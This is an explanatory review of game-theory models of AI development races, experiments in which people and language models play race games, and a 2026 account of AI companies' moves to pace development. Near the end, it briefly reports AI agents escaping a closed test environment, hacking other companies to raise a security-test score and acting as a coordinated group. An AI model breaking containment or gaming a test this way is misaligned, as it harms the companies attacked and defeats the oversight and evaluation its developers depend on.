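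A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − *D*, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as

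*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader chooses *D*/*e*, the highest level of safety that does not tempt the second team to overtake, or full safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. That would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win, which gives it a 40 percent chance of a payoff of 0.5. With the same lead, the chance of disaster would be 80 percent if enmity were 1 and zero if enmity were 0.2.

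The next table shows averages over many such races, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
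| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. With five teams instead of two, the average capability gap between the best two falls from 0.67 to 0.33, so the leader must take fewer precautions to stay ahead. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against a large field. For example, if capabilities range up to 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

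More surprisingly, the race was safest in every version of the model when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting a corner would change who wins, but a team that knows a rival is just behind it can see that it would. The race was usually most dangerous when every team's capability was public, though this could be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity was low and capability mattered little. The result seems to imply that developers should keep their progress secret.

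Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, showed that this advice depends on the original model's extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They replaced this rule with one in which a higher score only improves a team's chances, and varied how much. In their main example, with two bitter rivals, openness was safer than private knowledge unless a team 0.1 ahead would win more than about 65 percent of the time.

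In the model, openness leads rivals to cut more corners on safety when they discover that they are close, and fewer when they discover that they are far apart. The second effect matters more when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Complete ignorance is still never the most dangerous condition, but a real developer is bound to know something about its own work.

The risk rises if the model drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. Losing teams tend to be weaker and to have taken fewer precautions, and each team can leave part of the work of preventing a disaster to the others.

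### How many companies compete

Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a fixed capability. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

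In the model, a company can expect to gain by achieving AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but companies race anyway. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

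Giving each company more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner, but the critical number determines whether it also makes AGI safer. AGI becomes safer when there are few companies, because they can spend more on both speed and safety, and more dangerous when there are many. A government that limited computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that mergers or a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances.

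A company could also help by credibly committing to develop AI more slowly, because its rivals would then slow down too. This differs from the 100-player game, in which one player's restraint gives nobody else a reason to hold back.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

A company that would suffer as much from a rival's disaster as from its own may act as if the disaster did not matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, revised from a December 2025 paper) analyzes this case for two players about to deploy AGI.

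Suppose that AGI is worth 20 to the player who deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10. The AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 100.

- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Both choices have negative expected values, but deploying is the better of the two. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead, the two values would be −194 and −200, and deploying would still be better by 6. The expected loss from the disaster is the same for both choices, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

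In general, let the prize be *V*, the cost of deployment *I*, the chance that the AI is safe *π* and the cost of the disaster *D*. A player prefers deploying first to coming second if *V* is above *I*/*π*, which does not depend on *D*. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. In the example, these two thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. Tan called the range between them the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. A worse disaster raises only the upper threshold, so it enlarges the region without deterring anyone from deploying. If the disaster cost 1,000, the upper threshold would be 262.5.

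Tan also considered two players who each believe that they are more careful than the other, although they cannot both be right. If a player thinks that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, letting the rival deploy is worth −30 when a disaster is worth −100. Deploying first is then better by 16 instead of 6. If a disaster is worth −1,000, the advantage is 106. Under these beliefs, the players who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to race.

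These results hold only if the rival will deploy when the player waits. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect peace, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. But in a race, too, both sides may be able to wait, which would be worth 0 in the example. If the rival will deploy with probability *p*, waiting is worth −20*p*, and deploying is better only if *p* is above 70 percent. If the disaster is worth −1,000, *p* has to be above 97 percent, so a larger disaster is a stronger deterrent for a player who thinks its rival might wait.

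Tan proposed changing the payoffs. If the winner had to give 40 percent of the prize to the loser, the suicide region in the first example would disappear. Heavy liability for whoever causes a disaster could also eliminate it. Tan argued that liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, because developers cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be limited or total. Tan thought a small disaster would not slow the race, because being first would be worth as much as before.

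Both remedies need someone with power over all the players. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) therefore proposes a voluntary, self-funding scheme that would use gains from the race to speed up safety research.

### When a company does better to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two companies that can see and respond to each other's decisions. Each develops its technology until it decides to stop, and it cannot start again. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

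A company continues development as long as this raises its profit by a larger proportion than the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If another year of work would raise all its future profits by 8 percent, the company continues if the chance of losing them that year is 5 percent, but stops if it is 10 percent. In this model, a higher hazard rate makes the race shorter.

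Competition makes companies keep developing the technology for longer, because better technology also takes customers from the rival. In one example, two companies that always split the market evenly stop when the hazard rate reaches 30 percent per unit of time. If the company with better technology gets a larger share, they may continue until the rate reaches 80 percent. But if each can see immediately when the other stops, they go no further than 30 percent, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop as well.

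This reasoning is weaker when companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A company that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In another example, a company can expect to earn 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race until the disaster, and 0.74 if it stops and the rival never notices. If companies take more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that a rival has stopped, it is an equilibrium for both to race forever.

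That is a very long delay, since the disaster would happen after one unit of time on average. Stopping together is so much better than racing that stopping first is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the other company will notice in time. With faster detection, both companies always stop eventually. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. Once detection is fast enough, the average time they lose this way is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

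Low trust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that each company might be one that never stops. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with an average detection delay of two units.

| Each company's belief that its rival is willing to stop | What happens if both are in fact willing |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until the disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until the disaster |
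| 50% | The chance that both race until the disaster is at most 4% |

The percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in this example that a company will stop even if its rival probably won't. In the first row, both companies would rather stop, but they destroy themselves because neither believes the other will.

Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can even keep both companies from stopping. If each company believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, both can stop at an agreed moment as long as detection takes more than about 2.3 units on average. If detection is faster than that, each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units, because a company can then safely stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

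### Racing, pacing or both

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good. *Pacing* means limiting the speed at which AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances independently at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point there is danger, which may grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

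Suppose that a company's own full-speed development raises its profit by 30 percent a year, and its rival's full-speed development lowers that profit by 20 percent a year. Safety research moves half as fast as full-speed AI development, so a company that keeps pace with it develops at half speed. If both companies race instead, each gains 15 percentage points of annual profit growth from its own extra speed and loses 10 from its rival's. Each company has to weigh the net gain of 5 points against the hazard.

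| Yearly hazard rate of racing | Equilibria that are possible |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing only |

In the first row, both companies earn more if both race than if both pace, so they do not face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They would race despite a constant hazard rate of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about a one in three chance of disaster over ten years. The model includes only the companies' lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that cared about the wider losses would be more willing to pace.

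In the second row, both companies prefer pacing, but each does best to race if it expects its rival to race. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. This threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

In the third row, a leading company gains by temporarily slowing to the speed of safety research, even if its rival never slows down. The leader gives up 15 points of profit growth but avoids a larger hazard.

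Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed in this example, the two boundaries would fall from 5 to 2 percent and from 15 to 6 percent, because a company would gain less by racing. Pacing is also easier to sustain among patient companies if the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

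AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. If rivals can see only what a company has released, that company can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. The formula in Fudenberg and Koh's paper gives the longest delay between development and release at which companies can sustain pacing. The figures below continue the example, with companies discounting future profits by 15 percent a year.

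| Yearly hazard rate of racing | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |

Pacing is sustainable with any delay when the hazard rate is above 15 percent, but even a short delay makes it unsustainable when the rate is below 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

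Openness helps here because companies can respond to what they learn. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. A company that can observe its rival continuously can also make its own restraint conditional on the rival's.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small compared with the prize. People who argue against slowing down often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

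In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. If only one builds it, that side wins. If both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then takes something from the loser, unless its AI escapes control and causes a disaster for both. In the table, winning is worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −90.

| Chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster | Build while the rival pauses | Both build | Pause while the rival builds | Building is better if the rival's chance of building is above |
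|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Always better |
| 11% | −1 | −9.9 | −18.8 | 10% |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 56% |
| 50% | −40 | −45 | −50 | 89% |

In the first row, building is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would be better off if neither built, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the other rows, a side that is sure its rival will pause does better to pause too, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the chance of disaster equals the value of winning divided by the sum of the value of winning and the harm from the disaster. Here that is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. If the disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold.

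When the danger is greater, each side can hold back despite more doubt that the other will, though restraint is still not certain. At an 11 percent chance of disaster, a side builds if it thinks its rival is more than 10 percent likely to build, but at a 50 percent chance, it builds only if it is nearly 90 percent sure that its rival will.

More rivals make that tolerance easier to exceed, as in the pre-emption game. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, a developer with one rival that is 20 percent likely to build does much better to pause. With four such rivals acting independently, it does slightly better to build, because the chance that at least one of them builds is 59 percent.

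*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and three colleagues, gives a similar classification using an earlier model, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more. When the race would soon be over, a dilemma arose only at intermediate levels of risk, where developers skipped safety precautions although society would have done better if they had taken them. When the risk was high enough, developers took precautions without being told to. When it was low, they skipped them, and this was better for society too.

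The weakest part of the essay's argument is its assumed ratio between the value of winning and the harm of a disaster. A reader commented that the people in charge may value winning far more than the essay assumes, since superintelligent AI might save them from ageing and death. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of disaster reaches 50 percent. The essay reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of a disaster at 10 percent or more. That would place them in a stag hunt by the essay's ratio, but in a prisoner's dilemma if they care as much about winning as about avoiding disaster.

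### Why the models disagree about danger

Tan's cancellation also appears in the essay's table. If the rival is certain to build, the loss from a disaster is the same whether or not a side builds, but building gives that side a chance to win. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, building raises its payoff by 8, from −26 to −18, and the gain would still be 8 if the disaster were a hundred times worse. How bad the disaster would be affects the choice only if the rival might pause.

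Tan gives this as the reason the model differs from a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in the 2025 model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. Which model fits better therefore depends partly on whether developers think they can still influence one another.

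The size of a disaster and its likelihood also have different effects. In Tan's model, the size doesn't affect a player's decision to deploy, but the likelihood does, because an AI that fails brings no prize. If the chance that the AI is safe fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize would have to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before a player deployed. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster always wipes out all future profits, and the hazard rate varies. Tan's claim that a larger disaster doesn't deter developers is therefore compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's claim that a higher hazard rate does.

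In the 2013 model, teams take more precautions when a disaster would be worse, because enmity is the gap in value between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 10 and losing and disaster are each worth −10, enmity is 1, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If disaster is instead worth −90, enmity falls to 0.2, and the same leader takes every precaution. Unlike Tan's players, this leader can reduce the risk and still win.

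The last difference is whether stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assumed in *Racing to Ruin* that it does, but they also considered technology that remains dangerous after development stops. In that case, a company continues if the percentage gain in profit exceeds the rise in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the current hazard rate and the company's discount rate. Suppose another year of work would raise profits by 8 percent and the hazard rate by 1 percentage point, and the discount rate is 3 percent. If the hazard rate is already 5 percent, the threshold is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, so the company stops. If it is already 20 percent, the threshold is 1/23, or about 4 percent, so the company continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a company that expects to be ruined anyway risks little by continuing.

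This last assumption matters for AI policy. If only the development of new systems is dangerous, a frightening discovery should make companies more willing to stop developing them. If existing systems are already dangerous, the same discovery could make companies less willing to stop, unless stopping gives them time to make those systems safer. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes that possibility, because in its model safety research continues during a pause and eventually catches up.

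### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumed that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would give its owner an overwhelming lead in research, business and war. Tan took this idea from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and did not test it. In Tan's formulas, a second place worth 40 percent of the prize has the same effect as a rule that makes the winner share it, and either one removes the suicide region in the example above. In the model of Emery and colleagues, openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is nearly decisive. Some of the most alarming results therefore depend on an assumption about markets and military power that cannot be tested with any of these models.

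*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on Substack, argues that the first company to reach AGI would not capture the windfall its investors expect. It cites a stock market filing in which SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, puts the market it hopes to serve at $28.5 trillion. About 80 percent of this is business software, although the world spends only $5 to 6 trillion on information technology and software. The essay infers that the rest must come from money now paid to office workers as wages.

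The race could continue even if the essay is right. Each company in these models acts on the prize it expects, so a company that wrongly believes the winner will take everything cuts the same corners as one that is right. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep going even without a grand prize, because slightly better technology earns slightly more. They stop only when the hazard rate exceeds that gain. Evidence that second place is worth having would make these races less dangerous, but companies would still have ordinary commercial reasons to go ahead.

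## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

Companies in formal models calculate which option has the highest payoff and choose it. People may not choose this way, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers on a research website to play two rival technology companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and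 players who tied split them.

At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no risk.

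Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before they collected data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, the average player chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time under both caps, and the choice of gamble did not predict how often a player chose Unsafe. The researchers later added the 10 percent cap, under which the figure was 64 percent, a modest but statistically significant difference.

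### Which game they were playing

The cap determines whether choosing Unsafe was a mistake. The table gives each player's expected points in an average race of nine rounds if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Risk cap | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
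| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Two players who always choose Safe each get half the prize and 1 point a round, or 50 + 9 = 59. Two who always choose Unsafe would each get 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Under the 10 percent cap that is 61.2, so both do better by always choosing Unsafe and there is no dilemma. They score higher by both always choosing Safe only when the cap is above about 13 percent.

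Under the two higher caps, players who stick to one choice are in a stag hunt. Holding back is worth 59 against a rival who always holds back, which is more than going ahead is worth, but going ahead is better against a rival who always goes ahead. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the cap were between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the experiment's caps were in that range.

Real players could change their choice every round, which made restraint easier to exploit. In a nine-round race under the 90 percent cap, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, which is worth about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found only one equilibrium under this cap, in which both players start with Safe and then copy each other's last choice.

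Both players gained from the frequent Unsafe choices under the 10 percent cap, so these choices are not evidence of a failure to cooperate. If anything, the players held back too often. The results under the other two caps are more worrying, because players still chose Unsafe more than half the time even though mutual restraint was worth twice as much as mutual racing under one cap and almost nine times as much under the other.

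### Did people react to their rivals?

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. A pattern that researchers find this way is more likely to be a coincidence than one they predicted in advance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the most detailed analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). But the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe than others, gave a coefficient of only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057).

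There is less evidence for the effect in the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead, *p* = 0.048). When both had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. Position had no clear effect in a simpler analysis that estimated one average effect for all situations. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this was only marginally significant (0.217, *p* < 0.1).

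Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows that one round's choice caused the next. If people do copy their rivals, though, a player who chooses Safe makes the other more likely to choose it too, so copying could make a race safer as well as more reckless.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play this game and extended it to as many as five companies. They first checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time.

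The model's choices also depended on details that should not have mattered. The researchers put the same game into several stories and renamed the two choices P and Q. The story affected how the model played only when P meant Safe.

Only Qwen2.5-7B went through the full set of checks, and it was not one of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people. Those seven may have followed the game better, but the study does not establish that they did. The table shows how often five of the seven chose Unsafe, alongside the human figures for the rounds after the first.

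| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

GPT-5-nano looks the most cautious, but it also avoided Unsafe under the 10 percent cap, where two players earn more if both choose it. The Gemini models look the most reckless, though they chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its average rate of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds, 33 percent, doesn't show this sensible response to the payoffs.

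People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11 patterns, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three of them.

The models also chose Unsafe much more often when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. The increase ranged from 50 to 98 percentage points across models. People's measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. The results of a simulated race between language models may therefore reflect the researcher's description of the players more than the effects of competition.

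Only the two small GPT models played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size, whereas people in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's repeated dilemmas cooperated far less in larger groups.

This is weak evidence that the number of companies does not matter. There were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and cap, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. Under the 60 percent cap, three companies that always choose Safe can expect 36 points each. If one of them always chooses Unsafe instead, it can expect 46, and if all three do, each can expect 18. Adding the third company turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who understood the payoffs would therefore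 have more reason to choose Unsafe with three companies than with two, but the study had no matching two-company races to test whether this affected the models' choices.

### How often models choose what is best for both sides

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models more broadly, using 1,535 short scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote from a database of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons without knowing whether a rival country will. Each scenario has the structure of one of six two-player games, and the model being tested chooses for each side separately.

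The 15 models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time, but only 47 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, where the rate varied enormously between models. The table includes Chicken, a game named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
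|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better in prisoner's dilemmas than in stag hunts. But in a stag hunt, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by holding back when the other does, so these two models may have been responding more to the moral content of the stories than to the incentives. Gemini 3 Flash followed the incentives more closely.

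The models' choices depended heavily on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and Chicken. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models made the selfish choice in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A model that seems cooperative in a realistic story may therefore behave quite differently when asked to analyse the same decision as a game.

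The researchers also gave the models ways to cooperate. Telling models that a trusted mediator had recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Telling them about a binding contract raised it by only 3 points overall, and in Chicken it increased crashes from 6 to 38 percent. Models often drove straight on once they were told that the other driver would swerve.

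These arrangements existed only as text in the prompt. The mediator may have succeeded partly because the models tend to follow instructions, a tendency that a rival company's executives do not share.

### Tabletop exercises

People have also played AI races in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have been developing since 2019, in which players take the roles of government leaders and company executives and use cards and dice (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. The technology companies usually ended up racing. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority in their own decisions.

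This pattern is plausible, but the exercises are poor evidence that real companies would do the same. The players know the game is about advanced AI, and its designers have decided how fast the technology can advance and what safety work requires. A facilitator looking back on 43 games may also remember the dramatic ones best. To find out what causes the racing, researchers would need to run the game many times with different rules and count the outcomes.

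The opening scenario can also influence players' choices. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that began with a huge Chinese AI programme and an American company asking the US government for support. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations. They might have given different advice if the scenario had begun with an accident or an offer to negotiate.

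Exercises like these are better at revealing problems that simpler games leave out. RAND's participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese programme and the American company's request were true, whereas in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the computer told players exactly how far ahead their rival was.

### What real developers face

None of these studies tests how a company behaves when a mistake could kill its own staff and everyone else. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, a setback cost the winner at most a few pounds and did not hurt the rival. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a shared danger makes companies more careful, or if they ignore it because a rival might cause the same disaster anyway.

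The players also knew the exact odds of a setback and saw every choice their rival made, whereas AI developers have to estimate the danger and may not know about a rival's unreleased models. One person played each company by choosing between two buttons, so the experiment left out disagreements within a company, such as investors pushing for speed while safety researchers threaten to resign.

The players also could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or ask a government to enforce one. Their choices show how rivals may behave when they can communicate only by racing or holding back. That situation is much harder than the one real companies are in.

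## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

Real AI companies can talk to each other, and in 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

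Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from more time to study them. By 2026 he thought models had become a rich source of evidence about how training can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

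### From Davos to the staff statement

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one. Amodei also preferred a slower pace but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

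On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a security test.

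A week later about 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down, not an immediate pause.

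Signing was easy, but it could change what people at one company expected of the others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Public protest has a similar effect in Kuran's account of revolutions. But common knowledge alone would stop the race only if the companies are in a stag hunt.

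Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with his chief scientist. He argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", Semafor reported. His alternative, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), is to give everybody access to powerful AI so that a handful of companies and governments cannot control the future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped write the staff statement. When a reporter asked whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House, he replied that he would not use that word but that they had talked about the need to "pace" AI, according to posts collected by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

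### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In September Amodei asked companies to start slowing down. He gave two reasons. Since the summer AI had been speeding up its own development, and the agents in the July breach had acted together as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

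1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

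Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It offered the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted, "Dario is right." A few days later, Altman added that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* (Constantin, 2026).

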